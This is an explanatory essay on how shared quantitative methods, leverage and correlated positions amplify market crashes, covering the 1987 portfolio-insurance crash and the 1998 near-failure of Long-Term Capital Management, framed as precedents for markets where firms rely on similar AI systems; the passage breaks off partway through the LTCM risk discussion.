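# Financial crises driven by shared models and strategies, as precedents for AI

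## How a shared method makes separate investors sell together

A market can fall much further than the news would justify when many investors use the same quantitative method, or own the same securities, and have to sell at the same time. A quantitative method is any formula or statistical model that an investor uses to decide what a security is worth, how much of it to hold or when to trade. Cases of such selling range from the stock market crash of October 1987 to the turmoil in UK government bonds in September 2022. Regulators now study them as precedents for markets in which many firms rely on similar artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

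Competing firms can end up selling the same thing on the same morning without coordinating, each for reasons that look prudent from inside the firm. Explaining why requires some market mechanics and one formula from statistics.

### Borrowed money and borrowed shares

Leverage is an investor's total assets divided by the investor's own money, or equity. Someone who buys $100 of shares with $10 of savings and $90 of debt has leverage of 10. The debt stays at $90 when the share price changes, so a 1% fall in the price loses $1, or 10% of the equity. Investors use leverage because a 1% rise likewise adds 10%.

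The lender usually takes the securities as collateral, to sell if the borrower fails to pay, and lends somewhat less than they are worth. The borrower puts up the difference, called the margin. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2008) describes how lenders set the margin to cover the largest price drop they think at all likely, so that selling the collateral would still repay the loan. They usually estimate that drop using Value at Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days, such as 1 in 100. Many banks also use VaR to limit their own positions. When a position loses value, the lender or exchange makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral, and a borrower who has neither must sell.

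Short selling is a bet that a price will fall. The trader borrows a share, sells it, and later buys one back to return to its owner. A trader who sells at 100 gains 10 if the price falls to 90 and loses 20 if it rises to 120, and there is no limit to the possible loss. Shorting also ties up capital. In an example from *Market & Funding Liquidity*, a set of slides by Brunnermeier and Pedersen on their model, the short seller of a share priced at 100 posts collateral of 110. A short seller who is forced to close the position has to buy shares, which pushes the price up. When a fund that owns some shares and has shorted others winds down, it therefore pushes down the prices of the shares it owns and pushes up the prices of those it shorted, and both moves hurt anyone with a similar portfolio.

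### The selling loop

Adrian and Shin (2008), in *Liquidity and Leverage*, give the example of a bank that aims to keep its leverage at 10. The table below shows two rounds of a version of this example. The first price fall has an outside cause, such as bad news. The second, a further 0.5%, is assumed to result from many similar funds each selling 9.

| Step | Assets | Debt | Equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
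| Start | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| The price falls 1% | 99 | 90 | 9 | 11 |
| The fund sells 9 and repays debt | 90 | 81 | 9 | 10 |
| Everyone's sales lower the price 0.5% | 89.55 | 81 | 8.55 | 10.5 |
| The fund sells 4.05 and repays debt | 85.5 | 76.95 | 8.55 | 10 |

A loss of 1 led to a sale of 9. In general, a holder who wants to return to leverage L must sell L − 1 for every 1 lost. That means selling 1 at leverage of 2 and 24 at leverage of 25, roughly where Adrian and Shin place the investment bank Lehman Brothers in late 2005. Selling to reduce leverage is called deleveraging. The sale of 4.05 then lowers the price again and starts a third round.

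In this example, each round of sales is smaller than the last, and the selling eventually stops. This result depends entirely on the assumed 0.5% price drop. If the first sales had lowered the price by more than about 1.1%, the second round would have been larger than the first.

Some real institutions behave like the fund in the table. In US data from 1963 to 2006, Adrian and Shin found that households mostly did not adjust their holdings in response to price changes, so their leverage rose when their assets lost value. Commercial banks appeared to target a fixed leverage ratio, as the fund does. Securities dealers reduced their leverage when their assets shrank, which requires selling even more than the table shows.

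Lenders can also raise the margin as prices fall. Suppose the lender raises it from 10% to 12.5% after the first 1% fall. Equity of 9 then supports assets of only 72, so the fund has to sell 27 instead of 9. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this the margin spiral, as distinct from the loss spiral in the table. It arises when lenders cannot tell whether a price is falling because of news or because others are selling, and so treat the fall itself as a sign of greater risk.

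### How far a sale moves the price

The 0.5% stands for price impact, the change in price that a trade itself causes. Only so many people want to buy at the current price, and a seller who has used them up must accept less from the next. The most thorough measurement comes from Japan. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, followed every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Impact grew with about the square root of the order's size:

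impact ÷ daily volatility ≈ c × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

The exponent averaged 0.489 over 2,299 measurements, statistically indistinguishable from one-half, and c averaged 0.84. For a share that typically moves 2% in a day, an order worth 1% of the day's trading would therefore shift the price by about 0.17%, and an order four times as large would shift it by about 0.34%. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reports the same exponent for Apple's shares in the United States.

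In *Co-impact*, Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018) examined 7.7 million orders by institutional investors in US shares between January 2007 and June 2010. On average, the price moved with the square root of the net total, purchases minus sales, regardless of how many investors contributed to it. Ten funds selling 9 each therefore move the price as much as one fund selling 90. By the square-root law, that is about 3.2 times the effect of one fund selling 9, and each of the ten faces the full price fall. A fund in the table that had planned its exit as if it were the only seller would have expected the price to fall by 0.16% rather than 0.5%, and its second sale to be 1.3 rather than 4.05.

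The relation is loose, though. The orders in the sample made up around 5% of market volume, and the fitted law explained less than 0.5% of the variance in daily price changes. The law describes an average over many days and would be of little use for predicting the price change on a particular day.

A fire sale is forced selling that is fast enough to push the price below what patient buyers would pay. Brunnermeier and Pedersen attribute the lack of patient buyers partly to the fact that the traders who normally step in also depend on borrowed money, and cut their own positions when they come near the limit of their capital. A later recovery is one sign that a price fall was a fire sale, because real news about the companies would have changed the price permanently. Greenwood and Thesmar (2011), in *Stock price fragility*, review studies of mutual funds that traded shares because clients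 were adding or withdrawing money, and report that the resulting price changes reversed in about a year.

Ordinary accounts give little warning of this, because accountants value a whole position at the latest price, as if the owner could sell all of it at that price. Suppose a holder has assets of 100 at the latest price and debt of 90, so that equity is 10 and leverage is 10. If selling the entire position would bring 10% less than that price on average, the sale would raise only enough to repay the debt. More generally, the 2012 paper *A proposal for impact adjusted valuation* identifies a critical leverage above which a holder cannot sell the whole position without leverage going to infinity during the sale, and warns that standard risk management gives no sign of the danger.

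### Why large numbers may not help

If a thousand investors value a share separately, some will value it too high and others too low, and the mistakes will cancel out as long as the mistakes are unrelated.

Suppose that each of N investors makes an error with variance σ² (the average squared size of the error, if errors average zero), and that any two errors have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of N variances, each σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

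(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term vanishes as N grows. The second does not contain N at all, so it stays however many investors there are. The formula is a standard one. *Random Forests*, a chapter of the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, uses it to explain why averaging many similar prediction models brings only limited gains. With σ² set to 1:

| Number of investors | Variance at ρ = 0 | Variance at ρ = 0.5 |
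|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |

Increasing the number of investors from ten to a thousand cuts the variance of their average error by 99% when their errors are unrelated, but by only 9% when the correlation between errors is 0.5. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) describes a set of dependent sources as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand investors are equivalent to just under two independent ones. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the equivalent number can't exceed ten, however many investors there are.

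The arithmetic applies to forced trades as well as to opinions. Greenwood and Thesmar consider a group of large shareholders whose clients add and withdraw money. Their measure of a share's fragility contains the same expression, with client flows in place of errors. If those flows are perfectly correlated, any number of owners act as one. They tested the measure on US shares from 1990 to 2007, using mutual funds' holdings. Alone, it explained about 8% of the variation in later volatility, a fair amount given that these funds owned only about 15% of the median company. It is less certain that fragility causes volatility, because funds whose clients often move money may choose volatile companies, and the statistical controls only partly account for this. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to trading decisions by language models.

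The correlation ρ can change over time. Ten funds may trade for unrelated reasons in a calm month, then all receive margin calls on the same day because the same price fall hit them. A value of ρ measured in the calm month would be far too low for that day.

### Shared belief, shared rule, shared position

Investors can share a belief (the same forecast or valuation), a rule (the same instruction for when to trade), or a position (the same holding). These are easy to confuse, but investors can share any one of them without sharing the other two.

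Two analysts can agree on what a share is worth without making the same trade. Say both think a share priced at 100 is worth 120. One manages a bond fund and isn't allowed to own shares. The other buys it and intends to hold it for ten years.

Suppose one fund owns Japanese shares and another owns copper, and both have standing orders to sell a tenth of their holdings whenever these drop 5% below their peak. The two managers follow the same rule but may have no views in common. Their funds will sell at the same time only if Japanese shares and copper happen to fall together.

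Two large shareholders in the same railway company have a shared position. One might be a family that inherited its stake and keeps it for the dividends. The other might be a hedge fund that bought in because it expects a takeover and will sell if the bid fails. They don't agree on what the railway is worth or when to sell, but if the hedge fund sells in a hurry, the family's stake also loses value.

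Firms that value securities with the same model tend to find the same ones cheap and buy them, so they end up with similar positions. Traders call a position a crowded trade when so many similar investors hold it that they cannot all exit without moving the price. A shared rule for when to sell then leads them to sell at the same time. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) identifies similar trading strategies as probably the main reason institutions so often trade in the same direction. Trading records alone can seldom show which of these similarities was responsible. Bucci and colleagues note that investors may act separately on the same signal, but also that their data contain little about investors' motives.

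Even all three together do not cause a crash unless something also forces holders to sell without delay. Suppose two investors each own $100 of the same share, and its price falls by 10%. The first has no debt, so is left with $90 and does not have to sell. The second started with leverage of 5, which means $20 of equity and $80 of debt. The fall cuts that equity to $10 and raises leverage to 9. If the lender insists on leverage of 5, this investor must quickly sell $40 of shares to repay debt.

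Debt is the most common reason investors are forced to sell. Client withdrawals can also force sales. If clients withdraw 10% of a mutual fund's money, the fund may have to sell 10% of every holding, good or bad. A regulator's limit or a promise to clients can also force an investor to sell. The deadlines vary. According to Brunnermeier and Pedersen, a hedge fund's clients typically have to give at least a month's notice before they withdraw, whereas a loan against securities may last only a day. A fund with patient clients and a sound long-term valuation can therefore still have to sell within a day.

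Greenwood and Thesmar found that fragile ownership affected volatility less in shares where hedge funds tended to trade against the mutual funds' forced flows, and more in shares where hedge funds tended to trade in the same direction.

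## Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

Portfolio insurance is a strategy in which a fund follows a formula to sell shares as prices fall and buy them as prices rise, to keep its portfolio's value above a floor. Large US pension funds adopted it in the mid-1980s. A fund can use it without borrowing, so the obligation to sell comes from the formula rather than from a lender's margin call.

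### From option theory to a product

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price. An investor with shares worth 100 and a put at 80 can't end up with less than 80, before subtracting the cost of the option. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes showed how to imitate an option by holding shares and cash in proportions that change with the share price. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, two academics at Berkeley, turned this into a service for large investors and sold it through their firm, Leland O'Brien Rubinstein. It appealed to clients because it offered the protection of a put where no suitable one traded, or where costs or regulations kept them from using one. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, traces the term "portfolio insurance", in this sense, to an article that Leland published in 1980.

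The lecture notes *Investments* describe what the client ends up with as the larger of two amounts:

final wealth = max(f, k × W × M)

Here f is the floor, W is the starting wealth, M is the market's final level divided by its starting level, and k is the fraction of the market's performance that the client keeps. With W at 100, f at 80 and k at 0.95, a 20% rise in the market leaves the client with 114, and a 40% fall leaves 80.

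The vendors computed the right mix of shares and cash with option-pricing models. The simplest version of the strategy needs only one line:

amount in shares = multiplier × (total assets − floor)

The amount in brackets is the cushion. The table shows what happens to a fund with assets of 100, a floor of 80 and a multiplier of 4 when prices fall by 10% and then return to where they started.

| Step | Shares | Cash | Total | Cushion | Target for shares |
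|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Prices fall 10% | 72 | 20 | 92 | 12 | 48 |
| The fund sells 24 | 48 | 44 | 92 | 12 | 48 |
| Prices recover | 53.3 | 44 | 97.3 | 17.3 | 69.3 |
| The fund buys 16 | 69.3 | 28 | 97.3 | 17.3 | 69.3 |

After share prices fall 10%, the fund has lost 8 and has to sell 24, which is a third of its shares and three times its loss. In general, such a fund sells its loss multiplied by one less than the multiplier. This fund's multiplier is 4, so it sells as heavily as a borrower who keeps leverage at 4, even though it owes nothing.

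The fund also ends up 2.7 poorer, even though prices are back where they started, because it sold low and bought high. This loss replaces the premium it would have paid for a real put, and grows with the number of price swings.

The strategy assumes that the fund can trade as prices fall. With a multiplier of 4, a 25% fall before the first sale uses up the whole cushion, and a larger fall takes the fund below its floor. In *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, Rubinstein (1988) lists low trading costs and continuous prices as preconditions of every such programme, and accepts that the crash undermined both.

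### How a sale in Chicago reached New York

The firms that ran these programmes, known as portfolio insurers, mostly sold index futures rather than their clients' shares. Index futures are contracts whose value follows a share index, and selling them produced a gain in a falling market that offset the loss on the shares. Futures were quicker and cheaper to trade than shares, and several of the firms had no authority over their clients' shares. The main contract followed the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, and traded in Chicago, while the shares themselves traded mostly on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE).

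Index arbitrageurs linked the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York. An index future normally costs slightly more than the shares behind it. When heavy selling pushed the future's price below that of the shares, arbitrageurs bought the future and sold the shares, to profit when the two prices met again. The New York exchange's automated order system, DOT, could send out orders for hundreds of different shares at once, so portfolio insurers' sales of futures in Chicago led to share sales in New York within minutes.

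After the crash, President Reagan appointed a task force led by Nicholas Brady, and most of what is known about the selling comes from its report, usually called the Brady Report. The report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60–90 billion of assets, more than four times as much as at the start of 1987. That was 2–3% of a stock market worth about $3 trillion. Insured pension funds had typically put more money into shares as the market rose, reasoning that they could sell quickly. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) cites a *Wall Street Journal* article of 12 October, a week before the crash, about fears that insurance could turn a decline into a rout.

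### 14 to 20 October 1987

On Wednesday 14 October, at 8:30 a.m., the US government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected, and interest rates rose. The same morning, members of a House committee proposed ending tax breaks for corporate takeovers, and speculators sold the shares of likely targets. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, opened lower. Between 12:15 and 1:15 it fell another 45 points, which the task force attributed mainly to portfolio insurers selling futures and arbitrageurs passing that selling on to the stock market. The day's loss was 95 points. On Thursday the Dow was down only 4 points at 3:30, then lost 53 in the last half hour. On Friday it fell 108, its largest one-day point drop until then.

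The market had now fallen about 10% in three days. After such a fall, a typical insurance model required the sale of more than 20% of a portfolio, close to the 24 in the table above. On the lower estimate of $60 billion under insurance, that meant sales of at least $12 billion, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other professionals could work out roughly how much the insurers still had to sell, and some sold ahead of them, hoping to buy back more cheaply. A few mutual funds also had to raise cash to meet customer withdrawals.

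On Monday 19 October, sell orders so outnumbered buy orders at the 9:30 opening that many specialists, the exchange members responsible for trading in particular shares, did not start trading in their shares for up to an hour. At 10:00, according to Carlson, shares making up 30% of the S&P 500's value had still not started trading. An index uses the latest price of each share, so the published S&P 500 was based partly on Friday's prices. Futures had opened on time and much lower, so they looked far cheaper than the shares. Arbitrageurs placed orders to sell shares at whatever price they could get, planning to buy futures afterwards.

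Most of that gap between futures and share prices did not exist. When the shares finally opened, they were about as low as the futures had been, and the arbitrageurs had sold for much less than they expected. From around 10:50 they rushed to buy futures to cover themselves. Futures rose above the shares, and the stock market rallied for an hour.

Sales by portfolio insurers ended the rally at about 11:40, and by 2:00 the Dow had fallen from 2,140 to 1,950. Over that period the insurers sold futures equivalent to about $1.3 billion of shares, which was 41% of futures volume excluding trades by market makers (dealers who continually buy and sell to keep trading going). They also sold $900 million of shares directly. The last 100 points of the decline came after reports that the exchange might close.

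The day's worst losses came after most of the arbitrageurs had left the market. From about 2:00, DOT was running so late that many of them stopped using it. The futures market lost an important group of buyers, and futures fell to 20 index points below the shares. The gap discouraged people from buying shares, because shares looked expensive compared with futures and because the futures price seemed to forecast a further fall. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter. It closed at 1,738, down 508 points, or 22.6%, while S&P 500 futures fell 29%.

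Before trading began on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash. The Dow gained almost 200 points in the first hour. Portfolio insurers then resumed selling, and futures dropped 27% between 10:00 and 12:15, to a level that implied a Dow of about 1,400. The NYSE had barred securities firms from using DOT for index arbitrage on their own account. The Chicago clearinghouse, which collects money from traders who have lost and passes it to those who have gained, was late making payments. The delay started false rumours that it was insolvent and kept more buyers away.

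At 12:15 the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading for 50 minutes. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures reopened. The halt was the closest thing to an experiment that week, because it shut out most of the insurers. But it also took the frightening futures price off traders' screens, so not all of the rebound can count as evidence against the insurers. In the afternoon several large companies announced share buybacks, and the Dow closed up 102 points.

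### How much the insurers sold

The task force traced most of the large trades. Its figures for the insurers' sales are below, with futures converted into the equivalent value of shares.

| October 1987 | Futures sold ($ billion) | Share of traced futures volume, excluding market makers | Shares sold on the NYSE ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 | 0.5 | 14% | not given |
| Thursday 15 | 1.0 | 19% | 0.3 |
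| Friday 16 | 2.1 | 26% | 0.6 |
| Monday 19 | 4.0 | 43% | 1.7 |
| Tuesday 20 | 2.8 | 38% | 0.7 |

The selling was concentrated among very few firms. Three portfolio insurers accounted for $2.8 billion of Monday's futures sales. Insurers as a group sold almost $14 billion over the five days, but the task force estimated that their formulas required sales of $20–30 billion.

The insurers' share of Monday's futures volume was 43% if market makers' trades are excluded from the total, and 21% if they are included. The 21% figure is consistent with *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*, which used data from the futures regulator and put the insurers at 12–24% of the selling side.

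Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, studied the crash separately. The SEC's chairman, Ruder (1988), reported in *Testimony of David S. Ruder Concerning the October Market Break* that portfolio insurers sold at least 39.9 million shares on the NYSE on Monday, which is 6.6% of the day's volume. Index arbitrage and a related strategy added 37.6 million. These sales were concentrated in short periods. Between 1:00 and 2:00 p.m., insurance and arbitrage together made up more than 40% of the volume in S&P 500 shares, and during three ten-minute intervals they made up more than 60%.

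Rubinstein reports that most insured portfolios stayed above their guaranteed minimum, though many did worse than their owners had expected. He was a founder of the leading portfolio insurance vendor, so he had an interest in this conclusion. With no sales on Monday, the fund in the earlier table would have finished at 81.9 if its shares had moved with the Dow and at 76.8, below its floor, if they had moved with the futures.

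### Why modest sales could move prices so far

Leland and Rubinstein defended their product by pointing out that insurers sold only 0.2% of the US stock market's value on 19 October, and asked how selling one share in 500 could lower prices by 20%. Standard estimates supported their argument. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, summarise the usual view that selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 1%, in which case the insurers' sales over the whole crash would have lowered prices by about 0.6%. They put those sales at 67% of a normal day's volume. For sales of that size, in a market that typically moves 1% a day, the square-root law from the first section would also predict a fall of less than 1%.

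In *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, Gennotte and Leland (1990) built a model in which investors learn from prices. Most people who see a share fall don't know whether the sellers are following a formula or know something bad about the company.

A simplified example, which is not the model itself, illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose buyers value a share at 100 and will buy what the insurers sell at 2 below whatever they think the share is worth. If they know the selling is mechanical, the price falls to 98. Now suppose they suspect bad news and lower their valuation by 0.9 for every 1 that the price falls. At a price of 98 they value the share at 98.2, so the discount is only 0.2 and they don't buy. The price has to drop to 80, where they value the share at 82, so the same sales move the price ten times as far. In general, the price falls by 2 ÷ (1 − b), where b is the reduction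 in their valuation for each 1 that the price falls, and this grows without limit as b approaches 1.

The example leaves out that insurers want to sell more at 80 than at 98. Gennotte and Leland found that when selling increases as prices fall, and buyers take the fall as a warning, the price can jump from one level to a much lower one even if relatively few investors sell this way. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* reports that they showed insurance on 5% of the market could set off a 30% fall if other investors had no idea what the insurers intended. In 1987 the insured share was smaller, and the traders who sold ahead of the insurers on Friday knew what was coming, though few outsiders could have known the amount. If the pension funds had bought real put options instead of imitating them, the price of those options would have risen with demand, and everyone could have seen how much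 protection investors wanted.

Investors may also have made their mistake earlier, while the market was rising. Portfolio insurers buy automatically as prices go up. In *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987*, Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer (1992) argue that investors who underestimate the amount of insurance will mistake some of this buying for purchases by people with good news, and will bid prices too high. Once they learn how much insurance there is, they discard that inference and the price falls. The insurers' selling in October would then have mattered partly because it revealed how much insurance there was.

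The two theories fit different parts of the price record. From the evening of 13 October to Monday's close, the Dow fell 769 points. In the following weeks it settled between 1,900 and 2,000, recovering between a fifth and a third of the loss. The part of the loss that reversed looks like the result of a fire sale. The rest lasted, as one would expect if shares had been overpriced before the crash. Jacklin and his co-authors give one reason shares might have been overpriced, but there are plenty of others. The Brady task force judged that by August share prices had already exceeded both historical precedent and economic justification, and foreign markets without much portfolio insurance had soared as well.

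Kyle, who worked on the task force's staff in 1987, and Obizhaeva dispute the premise that the sales were small. They argue for measuring time in a market by the pace of its trading. By that measure, time runs about 225 times faster in the market for the whole index than in the market for a typical share. Selling 5% of one day's volume in index futures is then like selling 5% of a share's volume every day for 225 days. They used some 400,000 orders in US shares between 2001 and 2005 to estimate how much trades move prices. When they applied the estimate to the 1987 sales, they got a fall of 16.8%, while the market actually fell 32%.

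That would make the insurers responsible for about half of the decline. However, the method extrapolates very far from evidence on single shares, and its record on other crashes is uneven. It predicts a fall of 46% for 1929, when the actual fall was 25%, and a fall of 0.6% for the brief "flash crash" of May 2010, when the actual fall was 5.1%. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the speed of the selling accounts for much of the difference.

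### The case for the defence

In 1988, the economist Richard Roll compared 23 national stock markets and found that all of them had fallen in October 1987, and that the United States had fallen less than most. Few of these countries used portfolio insurance nearly as much as the United States did. In his testimony, Ruder reported that stocks fell almost 22% in London and 16.9% in Tokyo over 19 and 20 October, and that the Hong Kong exchange closed for a week.

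Some of the foreign losses were a response to New York. The SEC staff found that US markets mostly led the others. London was already down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, but a storm had closed the London market on Friday, so its prices did not yet reflect that day's American losses. Even so, London fell about as far as New York, although it had no comparable mechanical selling. Whatever made investors in London so ready to sell probably affected investors in New York too.

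Shiller surveyed investors immediately after the crash, and 605 individuals and 284 institutions replied. Only 5.5% of the institutions used portfolio insurance. About 10% of each group had a stop-loss policy, a plan to sell once losses reach a certain size. About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions recalled thinking or talking about the 1929 crash in the few days before the 1987 one. No individuals and only three institutions mentioned the takeover tax bill that the task force had named as a trigger. Shiller concluded that people were mainly reacting to the price falls themselves, and that portfolio insurance was a fashionable, more professional form of what cautious investors had always done.

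However, the 5.5% is a share of institutions, not of money, and a handful of very large institutions did most of the insurers' selling. An investor with a stop-loss policy who sells after a 10% loss also follows almost the same rule as an insurer, with or without a computer. If Shiller is right, the shared rule was more common than the Brady figures suggest.

Many others were selling too. In the task force's sample of large institutions, mutual funds sold $2.2 billion of shares on the NYSE on Monday, more than the portfolio insurers' $1.7 billion, and short-term traders sold about as much as the insurers. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the futures regulator, found no evidence that portfolio insurance and index arbitrage had combined to produce a downward spiral (CFTC 1988). They thought arbitrage had brought share and futures prices back into line with each other after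 investors had already changed their minds about what shares were worth.

The hour-by-hour record supports those who doubt the arbitrage spiral on one point. If arbitrage had been driving the crash, prices should have steadied when it stopped, but they fell fastest on Monday afternoon and Tuesday morning, when arbitrageurs had mostly withdrawn. Portfolio insurers could still have contributed, because their selling could push down share prices in New York without arbitrage. By then they were selling shares directly as well as futures, and the huge gap between share and futures prices was scaring off buyers.

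Portfolio insurance very likely made the American fall faster and deeper, but it did not start the decline and can't explain why markets fell worldwide. It left a few institutions with a backlog of sales to make at almost any price. Other traders could anticipate these sales but could not tell how large they would be. Serious estimates of how much portfolio insurance added to the American fall still range from under one percentage point to about half of the total.

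A shared rule was enough for this to happen, because the formulas prescribed the same trades whether a pension fund thought shares were a bargain at 1,800 or expected them to halve.

### Announcing sales in advance

If the damage came from buyers mistaking mechanical sales for informed ones, insurers could have reduced it by announcing the size and timing of their sales beforehand, a proposal called sunshine trading. In the example above, the price falls by 2 instead of 20 when buyers know that a sale carries no news. The economist Merton Miller, who doubted that insurance deserved most of the blame, thought that such announcements might have brought buyers in sooner. The task force's evidence gives the idea some support, because investors who buy on value need time to gather information before they commit money, and they had none on 19 October.

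An announcement also lets other traders sell first. Several institutions did so on Friday 16 October after correctly guessing that sales were coming, and a published schedule would have made guessing unnecessary. The outcome depends on whether notice attracts more patient buyers than opportunistic sellers. A portfolio insurer also can't know on Friday how much it will sell on Monday, because its sales depend on prices. It could only publish its formula, so that everyone could work out the sales due at each price.

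Better information would not have given buyers more money, either. The task force estimated the specialists' combined buying power on Monday morning at no more than $3 billion, a small fraction of what the formulas required insurers to sell. Its five main recommendations included circuit breakers to halt trading after large price moves, but not advance announcement of trades.

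## Long-Term Capital Management and the copied trades of 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund that came within days of bankruptcy in September 1998. It had borrowed most of the money it invested, and many banks and other hedge funds held similar positions. Unlike the portfolio insurers of 1987, it followed no formula for selling as prices fell.

John Meriwether founded LTCM after leading a very profitable group of bond traders at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. His partners included Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, who won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. Investors earned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996, and just under 20% in 1997, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999), a report by the heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and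 two market regulators.

Most of the fund's positions were convergence trades. It bought one security and sold short a similar but more expensive one, to profit when the two prices moved closer together.

### Newer against older Treasury bonds

In the 1990s the US Treasury issued a new 30-year bond about every six months. The newest bond was the easiest to trade, and investors paid extra for it. The previous one was almost the same security but cheaper, so it had a higher yield, the annual return to someone who buys a bond at today's price and keeps it until repayment. Krishnamurthy (2002), in *The bond/old-bond spread*, gives an example in which the two yields differ by 0.12 percentage points when the new bond comes out and by 0.03 points six months later. The trade has four steps:

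1. The trader buys the old bond, mostly with borrowed money, and pledges it as collateral.
2. The trader sells the new bond short. The cash from the sale goes to the owner who lent the bond, as security, and earns interest.
3. Six months later the Treasury issues another bond. Both of the trader's bonds are now old ones, and their prices have moved closer together.
4. The trader sells the first bond and closes the short position in the second.

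A general rise in interest rates lowers both bonds' prices about equally, so the trader's result depends on the gap between their yields. When yields are around 5.5%, the percentage change in a 30-year bond's price is 14 or 15 times the change in its yield. If the gap narrows by 0.09 percentage points, the trader therefore gains about 1.3% of the position.

The main cost comes in step 2. When many traders want to borrow the same bond, its owner can pay them less interest on their cash. If the owner pays 2 percentage points a year below the normal rate, the trader loses 1% over six months, which is most of the gain. Krishnamurthy calculated that if a trader had repeated the trade from June 1995 to November 1999, this cost would have reduced the average profit to almost nothing. The trade made money before the autumn of 1998 and lost money afterwards.

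### Swap spreads

An interest-rate swap is a contract in which two parties exchange interest payments on an agreed sum, usually a fixed rate for a floating one. The sum itself never changes hands. The swap spread is the fixed rate in the contract minus the yield of a government bond with the same maturity. In 1998 LTCM was betting that this spread would narrow in the United States and Britain.

*Risk and Return in Fixed-Income Arbitrage*, by Duarte, Longstaff and Yu, describes the two halves of such a bet. The trader agrees to receive the fixed rate in a swap and pay Libor, a floating rate based on what large banks charge each other for loans. The trader also sells a government bond short and earns another floating rate, the repo rate, on the proceeds. The table shows the yearly payments on $100, using invented interest rates.

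| | Trader receives | Trader pays |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | $6.00 (fixed rate) | $5.27 (Libor) |
| Bond sold short | $5.00 (repo rate) | $5.50 (interest on the bond) |
| Total | $11.00 | $10.77 |

The trader earns $0.23 a year, the swap spread of 0.50 minus the gap of 0.27 between the two floating rates. The actual gap averaged about 0.27 points from 1988 to 2004 and was fairly stable.

The position's value also changes with the swap spread. If the spread on new swaps narrows to 0.40, a contract that pays 0.50 becomes more valuable, and the trader can close it early at a profit. If the spread widens by 0.23 points, a nine-year position shows a loss of about 1.6%, and the trader faces a margin call. A trader who can meet every margin call until the contracts end still earns the original 0.50, but one who cannot may lose the loan while the trade is at a loss. Stories.Finance's *How Much of a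 Good Trade Is Too Much?* explains this risk for a similar trade.

### Why LTCM borrowed so much

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who interviewed LTCM's partners and several of their rivals, describes one of the fund's swap-spread trades in *Arbitrage* (2006). The trade, a bet that the spread would widen, earned $35 million in at most eight months on a $5 billion position, a profit of only 0.7%. But LTCM had put in just $100–125 million of its own, so it earned 28–35% on its capital.

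| Leverage | Return on equity if assets gain 0.7% | Loss of equity if assets lose 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 1% |
| 10 | 7% | 10% |
| 25 | 17.5% | 25% |
| 40 | 28% | 40% |

The fund as a whole had assets of about $125 billion. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to its investors, which cut its capital to $4.8 billion, but it apparently did not reduce its positions. Its leverage was then about 26, compared with about 17 if it had kept the money. At that level, a 1% fall in the value of its assets would have cost it $1.25 billion, and it would have had to sell about $31 billion of assets to bring its leverage back to 26.

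These figures leave out most of LTCM's derivatives. In August 1998 the fund had futures contracts on more than $500 billion of securities and swaps on more than $750 billion. These sums overstate the risk, because many of the contracts offset one another, but they show how many trades other firms would have had to replace if the fund had failed. In a few futures markets, LTCM held well over 10% of all outstanding contracts.

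Lenders could have set a limit but did not. The Working Group found that banks restricted their own dealings with LTCM without checking its total positions. Feldman (2000), reviewing Roger Lowenstein's book *When Genius Failed*, describes lenders who relied on the partners' reputations.

### How the fund measured its risk

LTCM estimated its possible losses using Value at Risk. It needed a forecast of how far prices might move for each trade, and it deliberately made these forecasts cautious. For example, the US swap spread had varied with a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points a year, but LTCM assumed 0.15.

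The risk of a portfolio of many trades depends heavily on the correlations between them. LTCM's trades seemed to have little in common. The shape of the Japanese yield curve, for example, has no obvious connection with American mortgages or the success of a particular merger. Five years of data showed correlations of 0.1 or less. The partners knew that owning the same things as their competitors might create some correlation, and Meriwether told MacKenzie that they assumed a correlation of about 0.3 in their analyses. In the crisis, correlations reached about 0.7.

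The formula for the variance of an average, from the first section, gives a rough idea of the effect of correlation. LTCM had 13 major positions. If they had been equally large and risky, the portfolio's standard deviation would have been 41% of a single position's with a correlation of 0.1 between positions, 59% with 0.3 and 85% with 0.7.
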